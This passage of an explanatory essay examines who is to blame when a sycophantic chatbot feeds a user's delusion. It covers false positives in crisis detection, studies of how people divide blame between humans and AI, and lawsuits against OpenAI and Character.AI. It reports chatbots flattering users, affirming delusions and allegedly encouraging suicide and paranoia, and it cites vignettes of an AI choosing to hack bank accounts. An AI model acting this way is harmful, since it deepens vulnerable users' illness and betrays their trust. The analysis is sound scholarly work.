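| Repair without fault | An explanation, and perhaps some compensation | The same, and help in finding treatment | The same as for the healthy user |

The healthy surveyor is more to blame than the others because he kept his judgement throughout, but this doesn't excuse the company. A financial adviser who flatters a competent client into a foolish investment wrongs the client, even though we can also criticise the client's haste.

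For the visibly ill surveyor, the difficult condition is knowledge, because the signs were in the company's data but no employee had read them. Still, a hospital that installs a heart monitor and leaves the alarm disconnected can't excuse itself by saying that nobody heard it. The comparison assumes that an alarm exists for signs of illness in chats. MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis* quotes Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms A's case. He hopes to find markers in chat logs that would identify people in an acute crisis. Companies might then restrict those people's access or, in the case of children, alert their parents. Until somebody has tested such markers, it would be unfair to blame a company for missing subtle signs, but a user's plain statement that they haven't slept for nine nights isn't subtle.

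The third surveyor accepted the risk of going without warnings when he turned them off. He didn't agree to flattery, and it is doubtful that he agreed on behalf of the sick man he would become. Somebody who disconnects his smoke alarm because cooking sets it off has been careless, but if bad wiring burns the house down, the electrician is still at fault. The timing of his choice also matters. Ms A asked for "magical realism energy" during a sleepless night, so we should give her request much less weight than a setting a rested person chose in the afternoon.

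### When protection costs something

Safeguards can also harm the people who don't need them. Most users who talk to a chatbot at four in the morning about prime numbers, angels or conspiracies are mentally well. Some are novelists, some are religious and some can't sleep. Adults are entitled to hold strange opinions without a company supervising them.

Rare conditions make this problem worse. Suppose that 7 users in 10,000 are in a psychotic or manic crisis, which is roughly OpenAI's weekly estimate, and that a program detects 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 630 people in crisis and 9,993 who are not. A company that locked every flagged account would shut out about sixteen people by mistake for each one in crisis. It might also cut off someone who has no one else to talk to, or reinforce a paranoid user's suspicion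 that people are trying to silence him.

These figures count against severe measures more than mild ones. If the program responds to a flag only by recommending sleep and suggesting a second opinion, the 9,993 people will suffer some irritation. A company that makes its chatbot less sycophantic restricts nobody. Paternalism means overriding a person's choices for his own good. A chatbot that does not call the surveyor a genius isn't doing this, because he can still believe what he likes after it shows him a counterexample.

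That answer doesn't cover every complaint. Some people who protested at the loss of GPT-4o found its warmth comforting, and they would be worse off with a colder model. Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can be warm without flattering people, because a warm style made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right. If so, a company could keep most of the comfort and remove much of the danger. A company that hasn't tried this can't claim that harm to its vulnerable users is an unavoidable result of pleasing everyone else.

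### Doctors, families and regulators

A psychiatrist can ask whether her patient uses a chatbot, what he discusses with it, and whether he would show her the conversation, even though she can't stop it from flattering him. It would be harsh to blame the emergency staff who didn't follow up the Danish student's mention of ChatGPT, since few of their colleagues would have known what to ask at the time. That excuse is weaker now that several journals have published such cases. MDLinx also reports that a psychiatric nurse practitioner advises people with a history of psychosis or severe mood disorder to recognise their vulnerability and treat chatbots as entertainment. A clinician could give patients that advice before discharging them.

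Families often notice the change first, as relatives and friends did in the case reports, but they seldom see the transcript and have little power over an adult. It is reasonable to expect a wife to say she is worried and to call a doctor when her husband stops sleeping. She has no general duty to read his messages, and if she argued with him every night without changing his mind, she did more than most. Parents of a 13-year-old have more authority, and so a greater duty to know what is on the child's phone.

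Regulators are far from any single conversation, but unlike users, they can require tests for sycophancy before release and reports of serious harm afterwards. A regulator that never asks for this information is in much the same position as Arizona, which had not asked Uber for a safety plan before the Tempe crash, and it can't later use its ignorance as an excuse.

A person can have a duty to prevent harm without being to blame when it happens. If the psychiatrist asks her patient about chatbots and he lies, she has done what her duty to protect him required and is not to blame for his relapse. Conversely, a company that releases a flattering model without testing it deserves criticism for carelessness even if, by luck, it harms nobody. Duties also grow with experience. Once the surveyor recovers, he will know what a sleepless week and an agreeable chatbot can do to him, so he will owe his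 family more caution than before, even if they forgive him for what happened the first time.

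## How do people allot blame?

Whom people would blame for the surveyor's ruin is a separate question from who deserves the blame. It matters because juries decide some claims for damages, and public anger can push companies and governments to act. Psychologists usually study it by describing an accident in a paragraph or two and asking people to rate how much each party is to blame. Their results seem to conflict, because people blame the human more in some experiments and the AI system more in others.

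### When both drivers make a mistake

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) describes cars with two drivers, each of which could be a person or a machine. One drives, and the other watches and is supposed to step in after an error. In every story, the car kills a pedestrian.

In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the other driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed whichever driver had swerved, human or machine. In other stories, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the other driver failed to step in, much as in the Tempe crash. Both drivers had then made a mistake, and participants blamed the machine less than the human, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in each of the first two studies.

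How much people blamed the machine also depended on its partner. When machines filled both roles, they scored 68. A machine that drove the same way scored 57 if a person was supposed to be watching it, and one that watched a human driver scored 53.

Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers because people blame the person more than the machine. But the difference in blame fell to about 11 points when participants read stories that looked like newspaper articles, and to 2.6 points in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Most demographic groups in that sample still blamed the person more, so the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

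The direction of the difference in blame can even change between studies. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) contrast these results with a 2021 study by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones across the situations tested. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the comparison people are asked to make.

### Working with a colleague or with an AI system

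People also judge themselves differently when their partner is an AI system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants. Each participant read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either a human colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but the story didn't show which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility with sliders that ran from 0 (all on the partner) to 100 (all on the person being judged).

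| Person judged | Mistake | Score with a human partner | Score with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Discrimination | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Another employee | Falsified finances | 51.4 | 64.6 or 65.6 |
| Another employee | Filing error | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Participant | Loans too large to repay | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Another employee | Discrimination | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Participant | Discrimination (later study) | 45.3 | 55.6 |

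The person's share of responsibility was between 7 and 14 points higher with an AI partner, whether the mistake was serious or trivial. Nyilasy and colleagues call this effect AI-induced human responsibility. Their paper gives two figures for one of the averages.

People do not always hold the human mainly responsible. In the first row, participants with an AI partner still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI system, though they excused themselves less than they would have with a colleague. Their answers also varied more, which the averages do not show. With two human employees, most people answered near the middle, but with an AI system they disagreed widely.

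Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People assume that an AI system works within limits set by others, so the employee seems to be the one with a real choice. Participants rated the employee as more autonomous than the AI system, and in a statistical analysis this difference accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point effect. The study found less support for two other explanations. Working with AI did not make people feel significantly more threatened in their self-worth. Participants saw less of a mind in the AI system than in a colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

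The autonomy explanation is plausible, but participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have justified their judgement by rating the employee as freer. Every story was set in a bank, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance.

The paper says the rational answer would have been to split the blame evenly, since participants had no reason to suspect either the employee or the AI system. That is doubtful, because a bank employee can have a duty to applicants to check an AI system's decisions, whereas the AI system can't have a duty to anyone. A participant who gave the employee 65 points for that reason wasn't obviously making a mistake.

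### What the AI system chose

Participants in those studies couldn't blame one party more without blaming the other less. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, instead asked for separate ratings from 0 to 100. In their stories, an AI system hacks into bank accounts, and the stories differ in how much of the plan came from its user.

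| Story | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI system chooses hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI system decides to seek money and chooses hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Carro and Lagnado, like Nyilasy and colleagues, suggest that autonomy explains the pattern. But the user also orders a crime in one of the first two stories and makes an innocent request in the other, which would reduce his blame however much autonomy the AI system had. The last two stories are a better test of autonomy, because the AI system has a good deal more of it in the final story. Its ratings hardly change between the two. People seem to consider whether the AI system chose the crime, but not how much else it decided.

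The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked a person for money and the person decided to hack the accounts. That person scored 94 for blame, while the AI system that had made the same choice scored 74. People therefore blamed the AI system more than its innocent user, but less than a human who had done the same thing. This means the two headline findings, that people blame machines more and that they blame them less, can both be true of the same event.

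Another experiment added the developer, who had rushed the product out by either skipping safety tests or ignoring a warning from them. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both cases. Their ratings of the user fell, but their ratings of the AI system barely changed. A further experiment described the AI system as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although his actions were the same.

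These participants partly behaved as if they were dividing a fixed total of blame, although nobody had asked them to. A juror who hears only about the surveyor and his chatbot might therefore judge the surveyor more harshly than a juror who also hears about the company's tests.

### When the AI system cannot be at fault

A jury can't assign a share of the fault to a chatbot, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the blame that jurors would otherwise give it. They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees as mock jurors and taught them a simplified version of the legal test for negligence. Each juror judged two of four invented lawsuits over a $100,000 loss.

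| Case | What happened | Answers that gave the AI system some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several programs, one of them an AI system, and a swindler used a recording to trick her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man passed on an AI system's diet and added his own advice to fast, and his friend ignored a warning about kidney disease | 9.5% |
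| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to repair his website, and it deleted his neighbour's business records | 37.1% |

In the first phase, jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system, and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both their cases, 69 (36.3 per cent) gave the AI system some fault at least once, mostly in the two cases where it had clearly contributed to the loss. One juror thought the AI system had some latitude of its own. Another blamed it for deleting the files, but added that it could do so only if the company's settings allowed it. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the ones in their cases.

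In the second phase, the researchers told the jurors that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. If the AI system's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company, Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. How much leakage they found depends on what they compared the new answers with. Three jurors had given identical answers about the leaked manuscript, with 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI system. They then revised them like this:

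| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 |

Juror A gave the company the AI system's whole share, so nothing leaked. Juror B kept the shares of the victim, the user and the company in proportion by multiplying each by 100/85. Nothing leaked if we expect jurors only to keep the proportions, but if we think the company should have taken all 15 of the AI system's points, 8 leaked, 2 to the victim and 6 to the user. Juror C's answer shows leakage by either standard, because the victim and the user both gained more than their proportional share and the company's share fell.

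By the stricter standard, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI system some fault, or 73 per cent. It went to the user alone in 31 of these, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. By the proportional standard, it leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27 per cent. (The other two answers had given the AI system all the fault, which left no proportions to keep.)

The higher figure is alarming only if the company ought to answer for everything its AI system does. Nguyen and colleagues give legal arguments for that view but don't fully commit to it. They wrote the kidnapping and weight-loss cases so that the company had not contributed to the harm, which gave jurors good reason not to move the blame to it. The lower figure is better evidence that some jurors turned against the victim or the user. Even that figure may include ordinary second thoughts, because no comparison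 group answered the same question twice with the AI system still on the list.

The victim and the user are different people in all four cases, but the surveyor is both, so any blame that shifted from one role to the other would fall on him.

The jurors were also better at ranking people by fault than at measuring it. In the second phase, when they thought one party had more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when a juror had judged two parties alike on these points, the shares the juror gave them were within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent at random. If a juror gives someone 70 per cent of the fault, we should therefore take it as a sign of who did worse, not as a precise measurement.

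In the last phase, jurors learned how their percentages would turn into money. Some learned a rule under which a small change in someone's share could decide whether the victim was paid at all, or whether the company might have to pay the user's part as well. After this, only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned more gradual rules. None of the jurors who crossed it and gave reasons mentioned the rule. One raised the company's fault from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, assuming that it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which the story never said. Another lowered a victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough for him to be paid, and repeated their earlier explanation almost word for word.

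### Cause, blame and payment

Experimental results can also differ because researchers ask different questions. When the user in Carro and Lagnado's experiment ordered the hacking, the AI system scored 62 as a cause but only 47 for blame, as one might expect if people thought of it as a tool. Judgments about who should pay differ too. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey by Gabriel Lima and others in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more.

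How people allot blame also depends on which parties they can choose from. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked people about manipulative chatbot behaviour. In a scenario about a chatbot whose reasoning was opaque, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and only 2 the user. If the model had not been an option, those 13 might have chosen the company. Awad and Levine's results give some support to that guess, because people blamed a car and its maker about equally, as though blaming the machine were a way of blaming the company. The mock jurors' answers suggest that the guess is only partly right, since most of those who had blamed the AI system did not transfer its whole share to the company.

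Companies can influence these judgements through what they tell users. Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* saw warnings that a chatbot might be wrong as an attempt to deflect blame, but still felt less sure that the company was responsible. Users of the role-playing service Character.AI disagree about who should be held responsible for what its chatbots write, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026).

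### Judging a whole conversation

All these experiments describe the harm in a few sentences, and most involve a single mistake or decision. There seems to be no published experiment on how people judge a long spiral in which a person and a chatbot gradually change each other's behaviour.

*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025) is probably the closest study to this question. It asked 298 people about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after a session with a therapist. The therapist was either a person on a helpline or an AI system. Participants blamed the human and AI therapists about equally. When the human therapist had been uncaring, they blamed him much more than the person who had trained him. They made no such distinction between an uncaring AI therapist and its developer, which suggests that a developer can't distance itself from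 its product as easily as a trainer can from a former trainee.

The story covers only one session and participants did not rate the patient, so the results don't show how people would divide blame between a user and a chatbot. Participants also blamed the therapist least when it had been warm and attentive. A flattering chatbot can seem warm and attentive to anyone who reads only a few of its replies, so people might blame it too little. But the warm therapist in the story also did its job well, calming the patient and guiding her breathing, which may be partly why participants blamed it less.

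A reader of the surveyor's full log would face a harder judgement than any of these participants did. His request for help with a letter to the government looks foolish on its own, but less so after twenty messages telling him that his discovery is real. The chatbot's replies would look worse to someone who already knew he would lose his savings. Researchers could test both effects by giving some people the full transcript in order and others only a summary that starts with his resignation.

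Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only whom people blame, not who is responsible. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that companies are morally responsible for harm from their chatbots because they keep some control after release and can monitor how people use them. That argument would be no weaker if nine people in ten blamed the surveyor. Experiments can still show when our judgements deserve suspicion. For example, it is hard to defend blaming a user less because a story describes his AI system as two parts instead of one.

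## How does the law assign liability?

Before a jury can divide the blame for the surveyor's ruin, his lawyer has to frame what happened as a legal claim. In the United States, this would be a tort claim, which is a claim for a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Each state has its own tort law, so suppose the surveyor sues in California, where most of the lawsuits against OpenAI are pending.

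He would probably sue for both negligence and strict product liability. For negligence, he has to show that the company was careless. Under strict product liability, the company can be liable however careful it was, if he shows that the product was defective and that the defect harmed him. There is no reported verdict yet on whether a company must pay for a chatbot user's delusion, so lawyers on both sides argue largely from cases about cars, drugs and hospitals.

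### The lawsuits so far

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the oldest of the leading cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that they had released the service recklessly, to teenagers as well as adults. The companies replied that the Constitution protected the chatbots' output as free speech. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (Brittain, 2025) reports that the federal judge, Anne Conway, was not persuaded and wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". According to Futurism, she let the product liability claims go ahead and dismissed a claim that the defendants had inflicted emotional distress on purpose. A judge assumes at that stage that the allegations are true,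 so Conway did not decide whether a chatbot had contributed to the boy's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege in Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* that he began by asking ChatGPT about homework, and that it became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI twice loosened its instructions on how the model should handle talk of self-harm, and that his use then rose to more than 300 chats a day. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

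Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. The claimants allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). Four of the suits concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, Joe Ceccanti, Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking. Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin brought the other three suits, which are the closest to the surveyor's case. They say that ChatGPT caused them to develop a delusional disorder.

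In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in what Fortune (2025) describes as the first suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide. His own estate brought a separate suit in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT told him that he wasn't crazy and that his mother was trying to kill him. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the second case because of the first. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he refused, since a finding about what caused her death might not settle what caused his. His ruling was procedural and did not address who would win.

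Users and people close to them kept suing during 2026. In April an anonymous woman alleged that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). In July a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the claimants, announced suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of conversation left them psychotic and that they are now recovering.

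Most of these cases are moving slowly because a court has to organise them first. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped twelve suits and paused them until another judge could take charge (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, while Raine's father and the executor of Adams's estate opposed it. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50.

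| Case | Who sued | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Mother of a boy who died | Settled in January 2026, before trial |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Parents of a boy who died | Pending in the San Francisco group |
| Seven suits of November 2025 | Three users and four bereaved families | Pending in the San Francisco group |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | Estate of Suzanne Adams | Pending in the San Francisco group |
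| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg | Pending separately in federal court |
| *Doe v. OpenAI* | Former girlfriend of a user | Filed in San Francisco in April 2026; no reported judgment |
| Hill's and Works's suits | Users | Filed in October 2026 and expected to join the group |

The companies settled *Garcia* without admitting wrongdoing, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, so the settlement doesn't show how a jury would have decided. The closest verdicts concern social media. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports verdicts in New Mexico and California that March against prominent companies for harm to minors. The surveyor can take some encouragement from them, but jurors may expect more of him because he is an adult.

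### Did the company owe him anything?

People and companies in California generally have a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others. A company that offers a chatbot to the public would find it hard to argue that it owes its users no care at all. The surveyor's claim is difficult because he lost a job and his savings, and courts seldom let people sue in negligence, or for a defective product, over purely financial losses. His lawyer would therefore have to present the delusion as a psychiatric injury and the lost money as its consequence. The company would reply that he made a bad career decision. A hospital record would help his case a good deal.

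The question of duty is harder when the user harms somebody else. The law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. One exception comes from the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, in which California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Claimants may want to extend this duty to chatbots, because users confide in them in similar ways. In a Florida suit over a shooting at a university, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

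Some claimants have argued for a duty on other grounds. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes a claim for negligent entrustment, the rule that makes a person liable for lending his car to somebody he knows is unfit to drive. This rule could apply to a chatbot only if the company knew, or had reason to know, how ill the user was, so a company that had flagged the user's account would be easier to hold liable than one that had noticed nothing. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim for negligent undertaking, the rule that someone who volunteers to protect others must do it with reasonable care. This could apply to a company that advertises safeguards for people in distress and then lets them fail in long conversations. Both rules might discourage companies from looking for signs of illness, unless courts also treat a failure to look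 as careless.

### Was the chatbot defective?

Strict liability applies to products, and it isn't settled that a chatbot is one. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to a delusional spiral, because a sycophantic design does harm through the ideas the chatbot expresses. The surveyor would say he is complaining about a product that agrees with whatever its user believes, not about any particular sentence on prime numbers.

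California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The surveyor would argue that nobody expects a calculator or an encyclopaedia to affirm a user's mistake more strongly each time the user repeats it. The company would point out that millions of consumers have used the same chatbot without losing touch with reality.

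Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused his injury, the company has to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This test suits a joint failure better because the jury can compare the flattering model with a blunter one without having to imagine a typical user. The company would argue that people value a warm manner. The surveyor's experts would answer that a model can be warm without flattering people, and would want to see any tests the company ran before release.

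He could also claim that the company failed to warn him. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is true, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that the mistakes will tend to match his own. The company would question whether a better warning would have changed anything, since a man who thinks a mathematician has taken a bribe may ignore small print. That is a fair point about the last week of the spiral, but a warning in the first hour might have worked.

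To prove negligence, the surveyor has to show what a reasonable company would have done differently. The four November suits over suicides also claim negligence per se, which lets a claimant use the breach of a safety law as evidence of carelessness. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Proving that the aid or encouragement was deliberate will be hard, because the claimants can't rely on a program's intentions and will need evidence about what people at OpenAI knew and chose.

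### Did the defect make the difference?

A defendant can be liable for harm that needed two causes, even if the defendant was not the main one. In a California product liability case, the claimant has to show that the defect was a substantial factor in the injury, and will normally fail if the same injury would have happened without it.

In a design case, the court asks what would have happened with a safer version of the product, not what would have happened without a chatbot. The surveyor loses if a blunter chatbot would also have led him to resign.

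Soelberg's estate faces this problem in its own complaint. The estate alleges that the killing and the suicide would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, and also that he was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world ChatGPT built. Both can be true, and a joint failure requires something like both. But a defence lawyer will read the second allegation to the jury. OpenAI relies on the same kind of fact in its answer in *Raine*, where it cites risk factors from before the boy used ChatGPT.

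Claimants can sometimes use statistics when nobody can reconstruct what would have happened to one person. In the invented example used earlier, 20 in 10,000 vulnerable people came to harm with a sycophantic chatbot, compared with 4 in 10,000 with a blunt one. If the flattery protected nobody, 16 of the 20 would not have been harmed without it. A vulnerable claimant about whom we know nothing else therefore has an 80 per cent chance of being one of those 16, well above the 50 per cent that a claimant must exceed. Among people who were not vulnerable, the figures were 2 and 1, so the chance is exactly 50 per cent and the claim narrowly fails.

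All 20 vulnerable people could win on this evidence, including the 4 who would have been harmed anyway, but the other 2 people could not. So a user's vulnerability can strengthen the statistical case against companies, even though they cite it to deny causation. Courts have used similar reasoning in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, but they can't yet apply it to chatbots because nobody has the real figures.

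### Could anyone have foreseen it, and did somebody else's act intervene?

A company is liable only for the kinds of harm that made its conduct risky, but it can be liable without having foreseen the details. The surveyor would therefore describe his injury broadly, as a psychiatric breakdown brought on by flattery, while the company would describe it narrowly, as a resignation over prime numbers. The narrow description won't help OpenAI much if the November claimants can prove that it received internal warnings about sycophancy.

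Suicide makes liability harder to establish because courts traditionally treated it as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does, or had caused a mental condition that left the person unable to control the impulse. A family relying on the second exception has to show that the chatbot helped produce the condition, and the company will argue that the condition came first. Evidence of a feedback loop helps the family because, if each reply made the user worse, his final decision was less independent of the chatbot than it appears.

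Families can also cite *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in which a Massachusetts judge convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 for encouraging a friend's suicide. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre draws this comparison in Psychiatric Times (2026). The case helps show that words can count as a cause of death. But it was a criminal case against a person who knew what she was urging, so it gives less support to a claim that a company designed its product badly.

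A third person's crime, such as the killing of Suzanne Adams, can also break the chain of causation unless it was foreseeable. Her estate will presumably argue that violence is a foreseeable result of telling a paranoid man that his fears are justified. A court would be more likely to reduce the surveyor's damages because he resigned than to hold that his resignation ended the company's liability.

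OpenAI's other defences in *Raine* include misuse, comparative fault and Section 230, a federal law about online content, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. The company cites terms of use that require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid questions about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Edelson's reply is stronger the more the product contributed to what the company calls misuse, and would be weaker if the user were a well-rested adult who had worked hard to get round a safeguard.

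Section 230 protects online services from liability for what other people write, but not for content they helped develop. In a delusional spiral, a chatbot that links a man's pattern to encryption and drafts his letter has helped develop the content. The company could still argue that the chatbot merely returned the user's own ideas, but that defence looks weak in a joint failure. Higher courts have yet to settle how the law applies to chatbots.

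### A fragile claimant

Under an old rule, a defendant takes the victim as he finds him. If a careless cyclist knocks over a man with brittle bones, who breaks a hip where most people would have had a bruise, the cyclist has to pay for the broken hip. So the company couldn't reduce the surveyor's damages merely because a better-rested man would have recovered in a day.

The rule helps him less than it seems to. It determines how much harm a defendant must pay for once he has wronged somebody, and the company will argue that agreeing with a stranger about prime numbers is not a wrong. The rule also doesn't make a defendant pay for harm that would have happened anyway. If the man with bipolar disorder who sued in July was already ill, OpenAI would owe him at most for the harm ChatGPT added. A jury would have to estimate how his illness would have progressed without ChatGPT, and his doctors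 may not know.

If the surveyor wins, he can ask for his lost earnings and savings, the cost of treatment, and compensation for his suffering. He might also get punitive damages if he can prove that managers knowingly disregarded the danger. Bereaved relatives can claim for their own loss and for what the dead person suffered. Besides money, Adams's estate and Raine's parents have asked for court orders requiring OpenAI to install safeguards.

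### Dividing 100,000 dollars

Suppose the surveyor lost $100,000 and had used the chatbot through an app whose owner licensed the model from its developer. A jury finds him 30 percent at fault, the developer 50 percent and the app's owner 20 percent. The amount he recovers depends on how his state treats a claimant's own fault and whether it allows him to collect one defendant's share from the other.

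Nguyen and colleagues set out the main rules. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the plaintiff's damages by his share of the fault, which leaves him entitled to 70,000 dollars. Under contributory negligence, which a handful of states such as Virginia and Maryland still apply, he gets nothing if he was at all at fault. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, he can collect everything he is entitled to from either defendant, which can then try to recover the other's share.

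California uses comparative negligence, including in strict product liability. Defendants are jointly liable for financial losses but only severally liable for suffering. The last row of the table assumes that 60,000 dollars of his loss is financial and 40,000 is for suffering.

| Rule | He receives if both can pay | He receives if the app's owner is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | 0 | 0 |
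| Comparative negligence, several liability | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| California's mixture | 70,000 | 62,000 |

In the California case, the developer pays 70 per cent of the financial loss (42,000 dollars) and only its own 50 per cent share of the sum for suffering (20,000 dollars).

Many states use a threshold instead. Under a 50 per cent bar, a claimant who is 49 per cent at fault receives 51,000 dollars, and one who is 50 per cent at fault receives nothing. Other states set the bar at 51 per cent, so the second claimant would receive 50,000. Some have a similar threshold for defendants, so the developer would have to cover the bankrupt owner's share if it were 51 per cent at fault, but not if it were 50 per cent at fault. Jurors aren't precise enough for such rules, since the mock jurors described earlier were better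 at ranking people by fault than at measuring it. The threshold may also influence real juries' verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue in which juries in states with a 51 per cent bar were less likely to put more than half of the fault on the victim, although we can't tell from the comparison whether the bar was the reason.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, as a narrow exception in states that have otherwise limited it. They hope to protect victims when blame for the AI system falls on a user who can't pay. For example, if a jury put 80 per cent of a 100,000-dollar loss on Soelberg and 20 per cent on OpenAI, Adams's estate could collect 20,000 dollars from the company under several liability and the full 100,000 dollars under joint and several liability.

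It would not help the surveyor if he had used the developer's own app. He would be both the user and the victim, with only one company to sue, and the whole dispute would be about his own share of the fault. Courts have often considered a claimant's mental illness when deciding whether he took reasonable care of himself. The surveyor's lawyer would want the jury to judge him by his condition that month, while the company would want them to look at what he did before he became ill.

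### Statutes and a warning letter

The European Union has answered some of these questions with legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so people harmed by GPT-4o in 2025 can't rely on it. A substantial update after that date can bring an older system under the new rules. Member states must write the directive into their own law by the same date.

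The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. A surveyor with a diagnosed delusional disorder could claim for the disorder and for the earnings he lost because of it. The directive doesn't cover financial loss by itself, so a man who was merely talked into a foolish resignation could not claim. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume that a defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect. Claimants will want to argue that delusions are typical of sycophancy, and companies will answer that there is too little psychiatric evidence for this.

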